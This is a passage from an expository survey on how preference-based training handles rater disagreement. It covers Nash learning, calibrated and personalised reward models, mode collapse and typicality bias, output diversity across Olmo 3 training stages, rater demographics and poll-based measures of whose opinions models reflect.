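Real reward models use far more features than length, but fitting most pairs well can still mean fitting a few badly. Halpern and colleagues attribute the earlier result about weighted sums of features to Ge and colleagues and say it covers a broad family of loss functions. Hollender and Kraiczy extended it to more flexible reward models.

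Both results prove that bad cases exist but give little indication of how common they are. Developers also often adjust the features during training, so the reward model may learn to detect the error. But this failure can occur even when all raters agree, so nobody can defend it as a compromise. Developers can easily check for it by taking the pairs on which all raters agreed and counting how many the reward model ranks in the opposite order.

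### Disagreement in real labels

Most of these results are mathematical, but two studies from 2026 looked at what majority decisions discard in real human labels. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each question had three machine-written answers and three judges, who could accept as many of the answers as they liked. On 79% of the questions, two or more answers each had the approval of at least two judges, so a method that kept only one answer would discard others that most of the judges accepted.

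The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence. One can defend either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A forced choice between them would always produce a winner and hide that many people accept both. In the study, judges accepted more than one answer 70% of the time.

The 79% is about what chance would produce. The judges accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers. By a stricter count, 21% of the questions had at least two answers that all three judges accepted, compared with about 18% expected by chance. Both figures therefore mostly reflect how readily the judges accepted answers. The judges' written reasons suggest that some of the discarded answers appealed to distinct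 cultural viewpoints, but the paper offers these reasons only as examples.

Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model. A reward model scores every answer, so a close runner-up gets a close score, and a language model trained on those scores would stop giving it only under strong optimisation. On 41% of the questions, there was no single top answer. The study is good evidence that forced choices hide what people find acceptable, at least among these 20 people, but it doesn't measure how much a trained model would lose.

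Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied a much larger dataset, HateXplain, which contains 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 49% of the training posts. On 43% of 950 disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive".

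The workers who disagreed seem to have noticed the same things but drawn the line between labels in different places. Workers had highlighted the words that led to their decisions, and on these borderline posts, pairs who chose different labels shared about as many highlighted words as pairs who chose the same label. Carelessness therefore doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, although with three workers per post the study can't rule out some error.

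The researchers then trained small classifiers in three ways:

| Training labels | Accuracy where workers agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Share of votes for each label | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Each worker's labels separately, with predictions then averaged | 83% | 55% | 50% |

The accuracy on disputed posts is hard to interpret because it appears to measure agreement with the majority label, so a classifier that agrees with the one dissenting worker would count as wrong. The method in the last row also averages the workers' views after learning them separately. The confidence figures are more informative. Training on majority labels made the classifier confident on posts that divided people, and training on fuller information made it less confident. Reward models may have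 the same problem when developers reduce several votes to a winner, but Muhumuza and colleagues didn't test any.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One proposed fix replaces the single score with comparisons between answers. In Nash learning from human feedback, a preference model estimates the chance that a random rater would pick one answer over another. Training then searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. This can be thought of as a game in which two copies of the language model compete to write the answer raters prefer, and training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither copy can gain by changing its mix.

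In the cycle described above, the equilibrium gives A 36% of the time, B 30% and C 34%, so the model's answers reflect the split. If one answer beats all the others, it gets all the probability. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the outcome, though adding near copies can. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the method's worst-case distortion equals the lower limit in the table above, for any starting model and any choice of pairs for raters to compare.

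Nash learning still follows majorities. If raters almost always choose the answer they prefer, even when the preference is mild, 60 raters who mildly prefer A outvote 40 who strongly prefer B, and the method gives everyone A. The total benefit is then 60 out of a possible 94, the same as with an ordinary reward model. The guarantee limits the size of such losses but doesn't prevent them.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured this loss using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, then used the ratings to measure how well each method's choices served six overlapping groups, which included the whole sample and groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning it got about 78% of the benefit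 it could have had. Picking coffees at random was better for the worst-served group, with a distortion of 1.12. Nash learning raised the average benefit across the whole sample but lowered it for several groups.

The simulated raters always picked the coffee they had rated higher, and with such raters the theory allows unlimited distortion. The distortion here was only 1.28, which shows how far the worst case can be from an ordinary population, although the result covers only four coffees. Nash learning for a real chatbot is more demanding than ordinary training in at least one respect, because the model has to keep generating opponents for itself. Munos and colleagues, who proposed the method, tested it on summarising text, a much narrower task than a chatbot's.

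### Two comparisons per rater

If each rater judges a pair only once, indifferent raters produce the same 50–50 result as raters evenly split between two strong preferences. Having each rater judge the same pair twice reveals the difference, because indifferent raters repeat their first choice about half the time, while raters with strong preferences nearly always do.

Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons from each rater can reveal how common each type of preference is, if the preferences have a fairly simple structure. Developers could then aim for the highest total benefit, protect the people worst served or pursue some other goal. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide, can supply similar information.

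This repair may be easy to try. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so OpenAI already had several linked choices from each person. The usual loss treats each choice as if it came from a different person. Collecting more linked data wouldn't help without a new training method, because Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower limit still applies to ordinary reward models and Nash learning when each rater makes several comparisons. The proofs also assume idealised raters and plentiful data for each prompt, and they are not evidence that the approach works on a language model of any size.

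### Several reward models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) preserve disagreement by training a small set of weighted reward models. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that rank one answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If raters split 60–40, for example, a model with a weight of 60% could rank the majority's answer higher and a model with a weight of 40% could rank the other higher. Each new model is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and the method doesn't require information about who the raters are.

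The paper proves that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error that developers will tolerate. In experiments, reward models built on Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, were trained on four datasets of comparisons. Two to four reward models together matched the raters' split better than any single reward model limited to yes-or-no verdicts could. This is a fairly weak test, because an ordinary reward model predicts percentages and might pass it too. Using more than about six reward models brought little further improvement.

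The method requires several raters for each pair, and each reward model needs its own training run and its own tuned language model. The researchers did not tune the language models. They approximated that step by generating 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and ranking them with every reward model, so the method has not been fully tested, even on a small model.

A calibrated set also can't recover strength of preference. In the example with the drivers, picking one of the tuned models at random for each user would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. The average total benefit would be 73.6, which is better than the 60 from A but far below the 94 from B. This is the "random draw" kind of average. Preference matching is designed to produce something similar with a single reward model by changing the tuning penalty.

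### Personalised rewards

A chatbot can also give different people different answers. If the 60 get A and the 40 get B, the total benefit is 100, which is higher than with any single answer. Gârbacea argues that current training serves an average user who may not exist, and cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks.

A separate reward model for each of millions of users would be impractical. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) instead uses a few basic reward functions that everyone shares and gives each person their own weights for combining them. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights.

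When a group needs a single answer, such as one traffic policy for a whole city, these personal reward models can vote on the candidate answers. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because adding a copy of a candidate can't change the outcome. This method repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes. Developers can choose and inspect the voting rule. So far Freedman has tried the approach as a proof of concept, with simulated raters who represent the values of different centuries.

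Personalising by group requires less data about each individual. In the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues also trained a method that takes people's group memberships into account, and the worst-served group's distortion fell from 1.28 to 1.08. In a second test, which used six answers to why the sky is blue, it fell from 1.36 to 1.07, but a language model playing different characters supplied the ratings. The method requires data on each user's groups both during training and afterwards, and small groups need proportionally more data. Neither test involved training a language model.

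Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles and make them easier to manipulate, and it may also increase flattery. She proposes personalising within limits, with the same safety rules for everyone. Personalisation should not change facts either. One user may want a one-line solution to the birthday puzzle and another a full derivation, but a reward model should not give the wrong answer "about 183" a higher score because a user likes it.

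## Why tuned models give fewer kinds of answer

If people repeatedly ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time, it will usually keep comparing time to a river. This is an example of mode collapse, in which a tuned model concentrates on a few common answers when many would be acceptable. (In statistics, the mode is the most common value.) *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) treats mode collapse as a failure of faithfulness, because the model does not reproduce the full variety of its training data.

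Repeating one answer is a fault only when other answers would be as good. Suppose a base model answers the birthday puzzle with 23 in 60 tries out of 100 and gives various wrong numbers in the rest, while the tuned model answers 23 every time. The tuned model's answers are less varied, but only wrong answers have been lost. If the tuned model also recommends a weekend closure every time someone asks about cars in the city centre, people who want ideas never see the alternatives. The number of different answers falls in both cases, so a good experiment also has to check whether the missing answers were worth having.

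### How a small lead becomes near-certainty

In the earlier example with three traffic policies, fitting scores to 100 raters' choices gave weekend closure 1.5, daily closure 1.2 and no closure 0. If the starting model gives each answer equally often, the formula for the ideal tuned model produces these shares:

| Optimisation strength β | Weekend closure | Daily closure | No closure |
|---|---|---|---|
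| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 5 | 82% | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |

The scores of the top two answers differ by 0.3, so the odds of weekend over daily closure are exp(0.3 × β) to 1. That is about 1.3 to 1 at β = 1, 4.5 to 1 at β = 5 and 400 to 1 at β = 20. The raters' opinions are the same in every row. At β = 20 the model is almost certain to answer weekend closure, which most raters ranked second, with 60 of the 100 preferring daily closure to it.

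### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that such results can occur even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme form preference collapse, in which the tuned model almost entirely disregards minority preferences.

One cause is the optimisation strength, β. Tuning raises the raters' odds to the power β, so if the starting model gives two answers equally often, a 60–40 split among raters stays 60–40 at β = 1 but becomes 98–2 at β = 10. Without any penalty for drifting from the starting model, the tuned model would give the majority's answer every time, even if raters were split 51–49.

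A lopsided starting model is the other cause, and it distorts the result even at β = 1. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time, but raters prefer B by 60 to 40. Multiplying the starting odds by the raters' odds gives

(90 × 40) : (10 × 60) = 6 : 1 in favour of A

The tuned model therefore gives A 86% of the time, although most raters prefer B. Raising β to 10 would overcome the starting model's bias toward A, but the tuned model would then give B 86.5% of the time, although only 60% of raters chose it. No single β works for every question, because the starting model's bias varies from question to question.

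Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided two small starting models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, are in practice. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared the probabilities the starting model gave them. One answer was often overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is part of the reason. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of one half, 20 extra tokens make a text about a million times less probable.

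This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares the probabilities of individual texts. A page in favour of closing the centre may be a million times less probable than another page that recommends the same thing. A model can therefore assign very uneven probabilities to individual texts and still divide its answers evenly between the two policies.

### Preference matching

The remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose is called preference matching. It replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximizes the average of

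r(x, y) − log tuned(y | x)

The second term is larger for answers that the model seldom gives. To find the best balance, let match(y | x) be exp(r(x, y)) divided by its total over all answers, so that the shares add up to one. The average above then equals a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between tuned and match. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best tuned model is

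tuned(y | x) = match(y | x) ∝ exp(r(x, y))

The starting model has dropped out of the formula, and so has β. A 60–40 preference now produces a 60–40 split of answers.

Removing the starting model can make the tuned model produce gibberish, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish and even a tiny probability for each adds up. In the experiments, the OPT model trained this way produced text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with 7 under ordinary training. Perplexity measures how improbable each token is on average, and natural text has a low value. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the variety bonus only to texts that are reasonably probable under the starting model, and keep the old penalty for the rest.

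With this change, the gap between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's, measured by the same divergence, fell by 29% on Llama (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% on OPT (from 1.16 to 0.68), but the preferences were still far from matching. The Llama model's output did not become more varied, as its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

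Preference matching also inherits any flaws in the scores. In the example with three policies, it would give weekend closure 51% of the time and daily closure 38%, as in the first row of the table, even though daily closure wins the direct vote. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models often fit their training data too closely. In that case the gaps between scores are unreliable, and a β other than 1 may correct for this.

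### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the ratings, assumed sound so far, are themselves biased. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. If raters do the same, they will prefer familiar, predictable text to equally good text that is less usual. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

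To measure how typical an answer is, they use the probability that a base model gives it. They then write the reward as the answer's true value plus a bonus for typicality:

r(x, y) = true(x, y) + α × log base(y | x)

The weight α states how much raters care about typicality, and is zero if they do not care at all. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

tuned(y | x) ∝ base(y | x) × exp(β × true(x, y)) × exp(αβ × log base(y | x))

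The last factor is the base model's probability raised to the power αβ, so it combines with the first:

tuned(y | x) ∝ base(y | x)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true(x, y))

When several answers are equally good, the final factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves the base model's probability raised to a power greater than one, which favours answers that were already common. The effect is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + αβ).

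Suppose a base model tells four equally funny jokes with the probabilities in the first row below, and α is 0.57:

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 48% | 31% | 16% | 5% |
| Tuned, β = 5 | 71% | 24% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Tuned, β = 10 | 87% | 13% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |

Raters find the jokes equally funny but slightly prefer what is familiar, so they favour the first. This happens even at β = 1.

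The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

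These weights were estimated from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total log-probability of the answer, so the weights need adjusting before they go into the exponent. For answers that are all N tokens long, the exponent is 1 + αβ/N. At β = 5, it would be about 1.3 for a ten-token joke and 1.01 for a 200-token essay, compared with the 3.85 used in the table. The table's percentages therefore illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for real answers.

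The bias could still matter for long answers. Training raises the odds implied by a rater's preference to the power β, so an advantage of 1.42 to 1 becomes about 5.8 to 1 at β = 5. That is enough to make a model noticeably more conventional, though it is still far from certain to give the conventional answer.

Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. One may ramble, be oddly organised or stray from the point, and a base model will often assign such text a low probability. Some of the apparent preference for familiar answers may therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which text sampled to be improbable was often defective, although human writing is not the most probable kind of text either.

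Models used in place of human raters seem to have a similar bias. The same paper describes a study by Wataoka and colleagues that found that models acting as judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper's own main finding is that tuning makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge. Replacing human raters with a model is therefore unlikely to remove the bias, although a tuned judge need not be much more biased than an untuned one.

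### What each training stage removes

Most developers publish only the finished model, so outsiders can't see when in training its answers became less varied. Olmo 3 is an exception. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares Olmo 3's seven-billion-parameter base model with 12 tuned versions on 15 tasks, including maths, programming, summaries and stories. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their main measure is the average distance between embeddings, which is zero when all 16 answers mean the same thing.

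Two of the versions went through all the usual stages. Think learned to reason at length before answering, from about 2.3 million demonstrations written by two other models. Instruct started from Think's first stage and continued with demonstrations from more sources. A third group, RL-Zero, skipped demonstrations and preference pairs and went straight to reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

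| Version | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The tuned models varied their wording more than their ideas. In story writing, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories from the base model amounted to about seven distinct ones, and sixteen from Think or Instruct to fewer than three. A judging model still preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. The loss of variety is visible only to someone who reads many stories, so a tuned model is the better choice for a reader who wants one good story.

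Karouzos and colleagues also tested how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all the missing variety was wrong programs. In maths, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and for instructions with strict format rules, such as a required number of words, 83% did. The loss therefore reflects both mode collapse and quality control, in proportions that depend on the task.

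The narrowing can also make errors harder to correct. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers and keep the most frequent one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this method made every model less accurate because the models' answers had converged on the misconception. On school maths, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly always the same.

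RL-Zero keeps its variety, but its versions solved only 50% to 61% of the school maths problems on a single try, compared with 93% for Think. Judges also liked their stories no better than the base model's.

### Different models, similar answers

Switching to another model may not give users much more variety, because different models often give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, with each model answering each request 50 times. It compared the answers' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto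 for a social media page, word for word.

For scale, the paper notes that answers to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But two replies about time will resemble each other more than either resembles one about phone cases. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison by using answers from 43 of the original models to measure the similarity between replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

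Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same style, but some remains unexplained. In the original study, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs expressing different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the 2,150 original answers and in 81% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups, rivers and weavers, but weaving was one of many rare metaphors, appearing in just 3% of the original answers that were checked. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the river's dominance is an extreme case.

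Neither study shows how often people would choose a river if asked the same question. The comparison is thousands of years old, so a model that uses it constantly might be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of them.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) does compare models with people, though on simpler tasks. In one, people had twice picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. They differed more from one another than from their own earlier answers, a sign that they hold different ideas and aren't just choosing at random. The researchers then asked ten small models to play 150 different people. No model showed as much variety of this kind as the human group, and models tuned on preferences generally showed less than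 closely related models that weren't. This is better evidence that tuning narrows a model below the human level, though naming a colour is very different from writing a metaphor.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured how often names recur in 44,782 stories written by 20 models in four languages. By default, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. Names such as Elara and Elias appeared repeatedly. When the usual names were banned, the models repeated new ones just as heavily, and the share of names that real people have fell by more than half.

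### Ratings, optimisation, demonstrations or format

The Olmo 3 results count against any explanation that relies on ratings alone, because Think lost 62% of the base model's variety before it was trained on any preference pairs. The demonstrations are the likely reason. Next-token training makes a model match the spread of answers in its examples, and two teacher models with similar training write alike, so a model can minimize its loss and still give a narrow range of answers.

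Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe more direct evidence of the same cause. Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock plot, about a man named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's tuning data. The model's habit of writing about Elias can be explained without a biased rater or a high β.

Ratings and optimisation may matter more in other models. The preference stage removed 23 points of variety from Instruct, which had more left to lose than Think. Olmo 3 also learned preferences mostly from machine-made pairs, so it is a poor test of human typicality bias. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu that found the opposite pattern, in which demonstrations preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Which stage reduces variety most seems to depend on how much the model has already lost and where its demonstrations come from.

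The chat format could also reduce variety. Chat models receive each request inside a fixed template that marks who is speaking, and Karouzos and colleagues cite a study in which Yun and colleagues attribute some of the loss to such templates. Karouzos and colleagues tested a different feature of the format by making Think answer without reasoning first. Its accuracy fell by up to 32 points on the harder tasks, but its variety did not recover, so reasoning before answering does not explain why Think is repetitive. The experiment does not show how much the template contributes.

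None of these experiments changes one cause while holding the others fixed. Even the comparison between Think and Instruct is imperfect, because Instruct was trained from a model whose range of answers had already narrowed. Still, the evidence that demonstrations narrow the range is the most direct. The mathematics of preference collapse is sound, but the size of the effect depends on β and on the gaps between scores, which developers rarely publish. There is good evidence of typicality bias in ratings, but weaker evidence that it is the main reason models repeat themselves.

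### Fine-tuning that restores variety

If narrow examples make a model narrow, varied ones should widen it again. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this on four small tuned models with answers from three large opinion surveys. Each model had to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Their measure is a ratio:

R = (chance that two of the model's answers match) / (chance that two people's answers match)

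A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and a higher value means they are more repetitive. Before training, three of the models had typical values between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. After training on about 3,000 human answers, all four stayed within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

Too little data could make things worse. The model that began near 1 rose to 2.2 on one survey early in training before it recovered. On programming problems, two of the four models started out more varied than human programmers, and training on human solutions brought them closer to the human level. Fine-tuning moves a model towards its examples whether the model starts out more or less varied than they are, so it has no built-in tendency to narrow the model.

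Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two chances in the ratio is at most the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human answers to the model's. Next-token training reduces that divergence, so a model that learns the human answers well enough must also learn how much they vary.

A ratio of 1 does not guarantee that the answers are right. If 60% of people answer yes and the model answers no 60% of the time, R is still exactly 1. The survey questions also had a short list of options, and a few thousand examples will not cover the ways people write stories. But the result does show that a tuned model need not remain narrow.

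### Is the variety lost or hidden?

Retraining may be unnecessary if the variety is still in the model. Zhang and colleagues' method, also called Verbalized Sampling, changes only the request. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five with their probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to any request, which is a well-worn joke when the user asks for one joke and a varied list when the user asks for a range.

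They tested this on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and other models of 2025. The scores below are the average distance between the meanings of 30 answers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

The method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. People who compared pairs of answers noticed the difference too, and their average rating for jokes rose from 1.8 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Most of the gain, from about 60% for stories to nearly 90% for jokes, came from asking for a plain list of several answers. Asking for probabilities as well added a smaller amount.

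Zhang and colleagues report that the method recovers 66.8% of the base model's variety. More capable models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as their smaller counterparts, whose quality sometimes suffered. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a similar effect on names in stories. When models wrote a story with blanks for the names and then proposed several sets of names with probabilities, repetition fell by 89%. Also tracking the names already used brought the reduction to 95%.

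Other rewordings help less. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

A model can give nearly the same joke to everyone who asks for one and still produce five different jokes when asked for five. This would explain why these results seem to conflict with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that mode collapse cannot be solved after training. They repeated the same request and changed only whether the model reasoned first. The explanation also fits the earlier finding that tuned models can estimate how opinion divides even when their own answers hardly vary. Much of the variety is therefore hidden, and the remaining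 third may be gone or may need a better request.

Variety that appears only on request is of little use to people who don't know to ask for it. If a million users each request one metaphor about time, most will get a river, and none of them can tell from a single answer that the others got the same. A company could have its chatbot generate several answers to each request and show one at random, though this would take more computing.

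Restoring variety also doesn't ensure that particular opinions come back. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model can give widely varied answers and still omit a viewpoint, or seem repetitive while keeping the viewpoints that matter most. Their measures can show that the range of answers has narrowed, but not whose views are missing.

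## Whose views the trained model reflects

Whether a model gives the typical view depends on which population is meant. In the car example, the most common opinion among residents may differ from the most common opinion among commuters, people who post about traffic, or the contractors who rate a chatbot's answers. Researchers have studied whose views models reflect by finding out who the raters are and by asking models questions from opinion polls.

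### The people who rate

Two of the fullest public descriptions of raters date from 2022. OpenAI surveyed the contractors who trained InstructGPT, and 19 of about 40 replied. For Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, surveyed a small team of regular workers and a wider pool:

| | OpenAI (19 replies) | Anthropic, regular team (28) | Anthropic, wider pool (115) |
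|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality or location | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% | United States | United States |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 65 or over | None | None | 2% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |

The two companies hired quite different people, but both ended up with many graduates and almost nobody over 65. These figures count each person equally, but a model learns more from people who submit more comparisons. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data.

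The companies also chose and instructed their raters differently. OpenAI screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%, and gave raters detailed guidelines, including an instruction not to assume that "the president" means the American president. Anthropic picked people who wrote well, on the hunch that they would also judge well, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

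Descriptions of later raters are less detailed. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, quotes only a general statement for Claude 3, which says that Anthropic uses several data-work platforms and that these engage and manage the workers. The document for Claude 4 includes a similar statement.

### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is the rate we would expect from two random raters if every comparison split the raters about 84 to 16. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

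Some disagreement comes from how raters weigh one quality against another. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed on 69.0% of comparisons when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.5% when they judged safety alone. When they had to give a single verdict covering both, agreement fell to 61.7%. Raters' training also matters, though it rarely reverses a verdict. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house raters with members of the public on 209 pairs of answers, allowing ties. The two groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time and opposite verdicts 4.5% of the time, so in most of their disagreements one group called a tie and the other preferred one of the answers.

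A single rater can be a poor guide to the group. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 online workers judge 900 answers and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Individual workers scored 0.32 against the average of the others, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 0.58 against the workers' average. By this narrow measure, a model can match the group's average judgment more closely than most individual raters do.

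### Different raters, different favourites

To find out whether different groups of raters want different things, researchers need to know who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records this for 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked to 21 models about topics they chose, and the researchers encouraged them to raise personal values and controversial subjects. They scored up to four answers to each opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

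The participants had a typical view of how important some qualities are in a model, but not of others. They rated each quality from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with modest spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings ranging widely on both sides.

The choice of raters also changed how the models ranked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, since even random groups of 100 people barely separated the ten best models. The rankings varied by subject too. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not in ordinary ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

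Kirk and colleagues then simulated having a small panel of raters choose one model for everyone. Panels of 100 American men made worse choices for the American sample as a whole than panels of 100 drawn from the whole sample. Panels of 100 white Americans did better than mixed panels for the sample as a whole but worse for its non-white members, a loss that an average over everyone would hide. The most popular model was people's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, though that is well above the 25% expected by chance.

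PRISM covers English-speaking online workers and models from 2023, with answers of about 50 words at most. It compares finished models and doesn't show what would happen if one company trained the same model on different people's ratings. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) come closer to testing this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, where they trained small reward models on PRISM and a similar dataset called Community Alignment. On PRISM, the distinctive style of the model that wrote the answer had the largest effect on how well the reward models predicted raters' choices, while raters' traits had only a modest effect. On Community Alignment, predictions were much worse for people with no more than secondary education unless the reward model had already seen their choices. However, nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the difference may be due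 to recruitment rather than schooling.

### Measuring the distance from public opinion

Pollsters ask multiple-choice questions, and a model assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can therefore compare the model's percentages with the public's. The most influential method is that of Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of moving needed to turn one set of percentages into the other. Moving everyone from "support" to "oppose" costs one step, and moving them on to "strongly oppose" costs another. With N options in order, the score for a question is

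score = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that everyone is at opposite ends of the scale. Suppose a poll asks residents about closing the city centre:

| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 20% | 40% | 25% | 15% | |
| Model that always gives the most common answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
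| Model that leans the other way | 15% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.90 |
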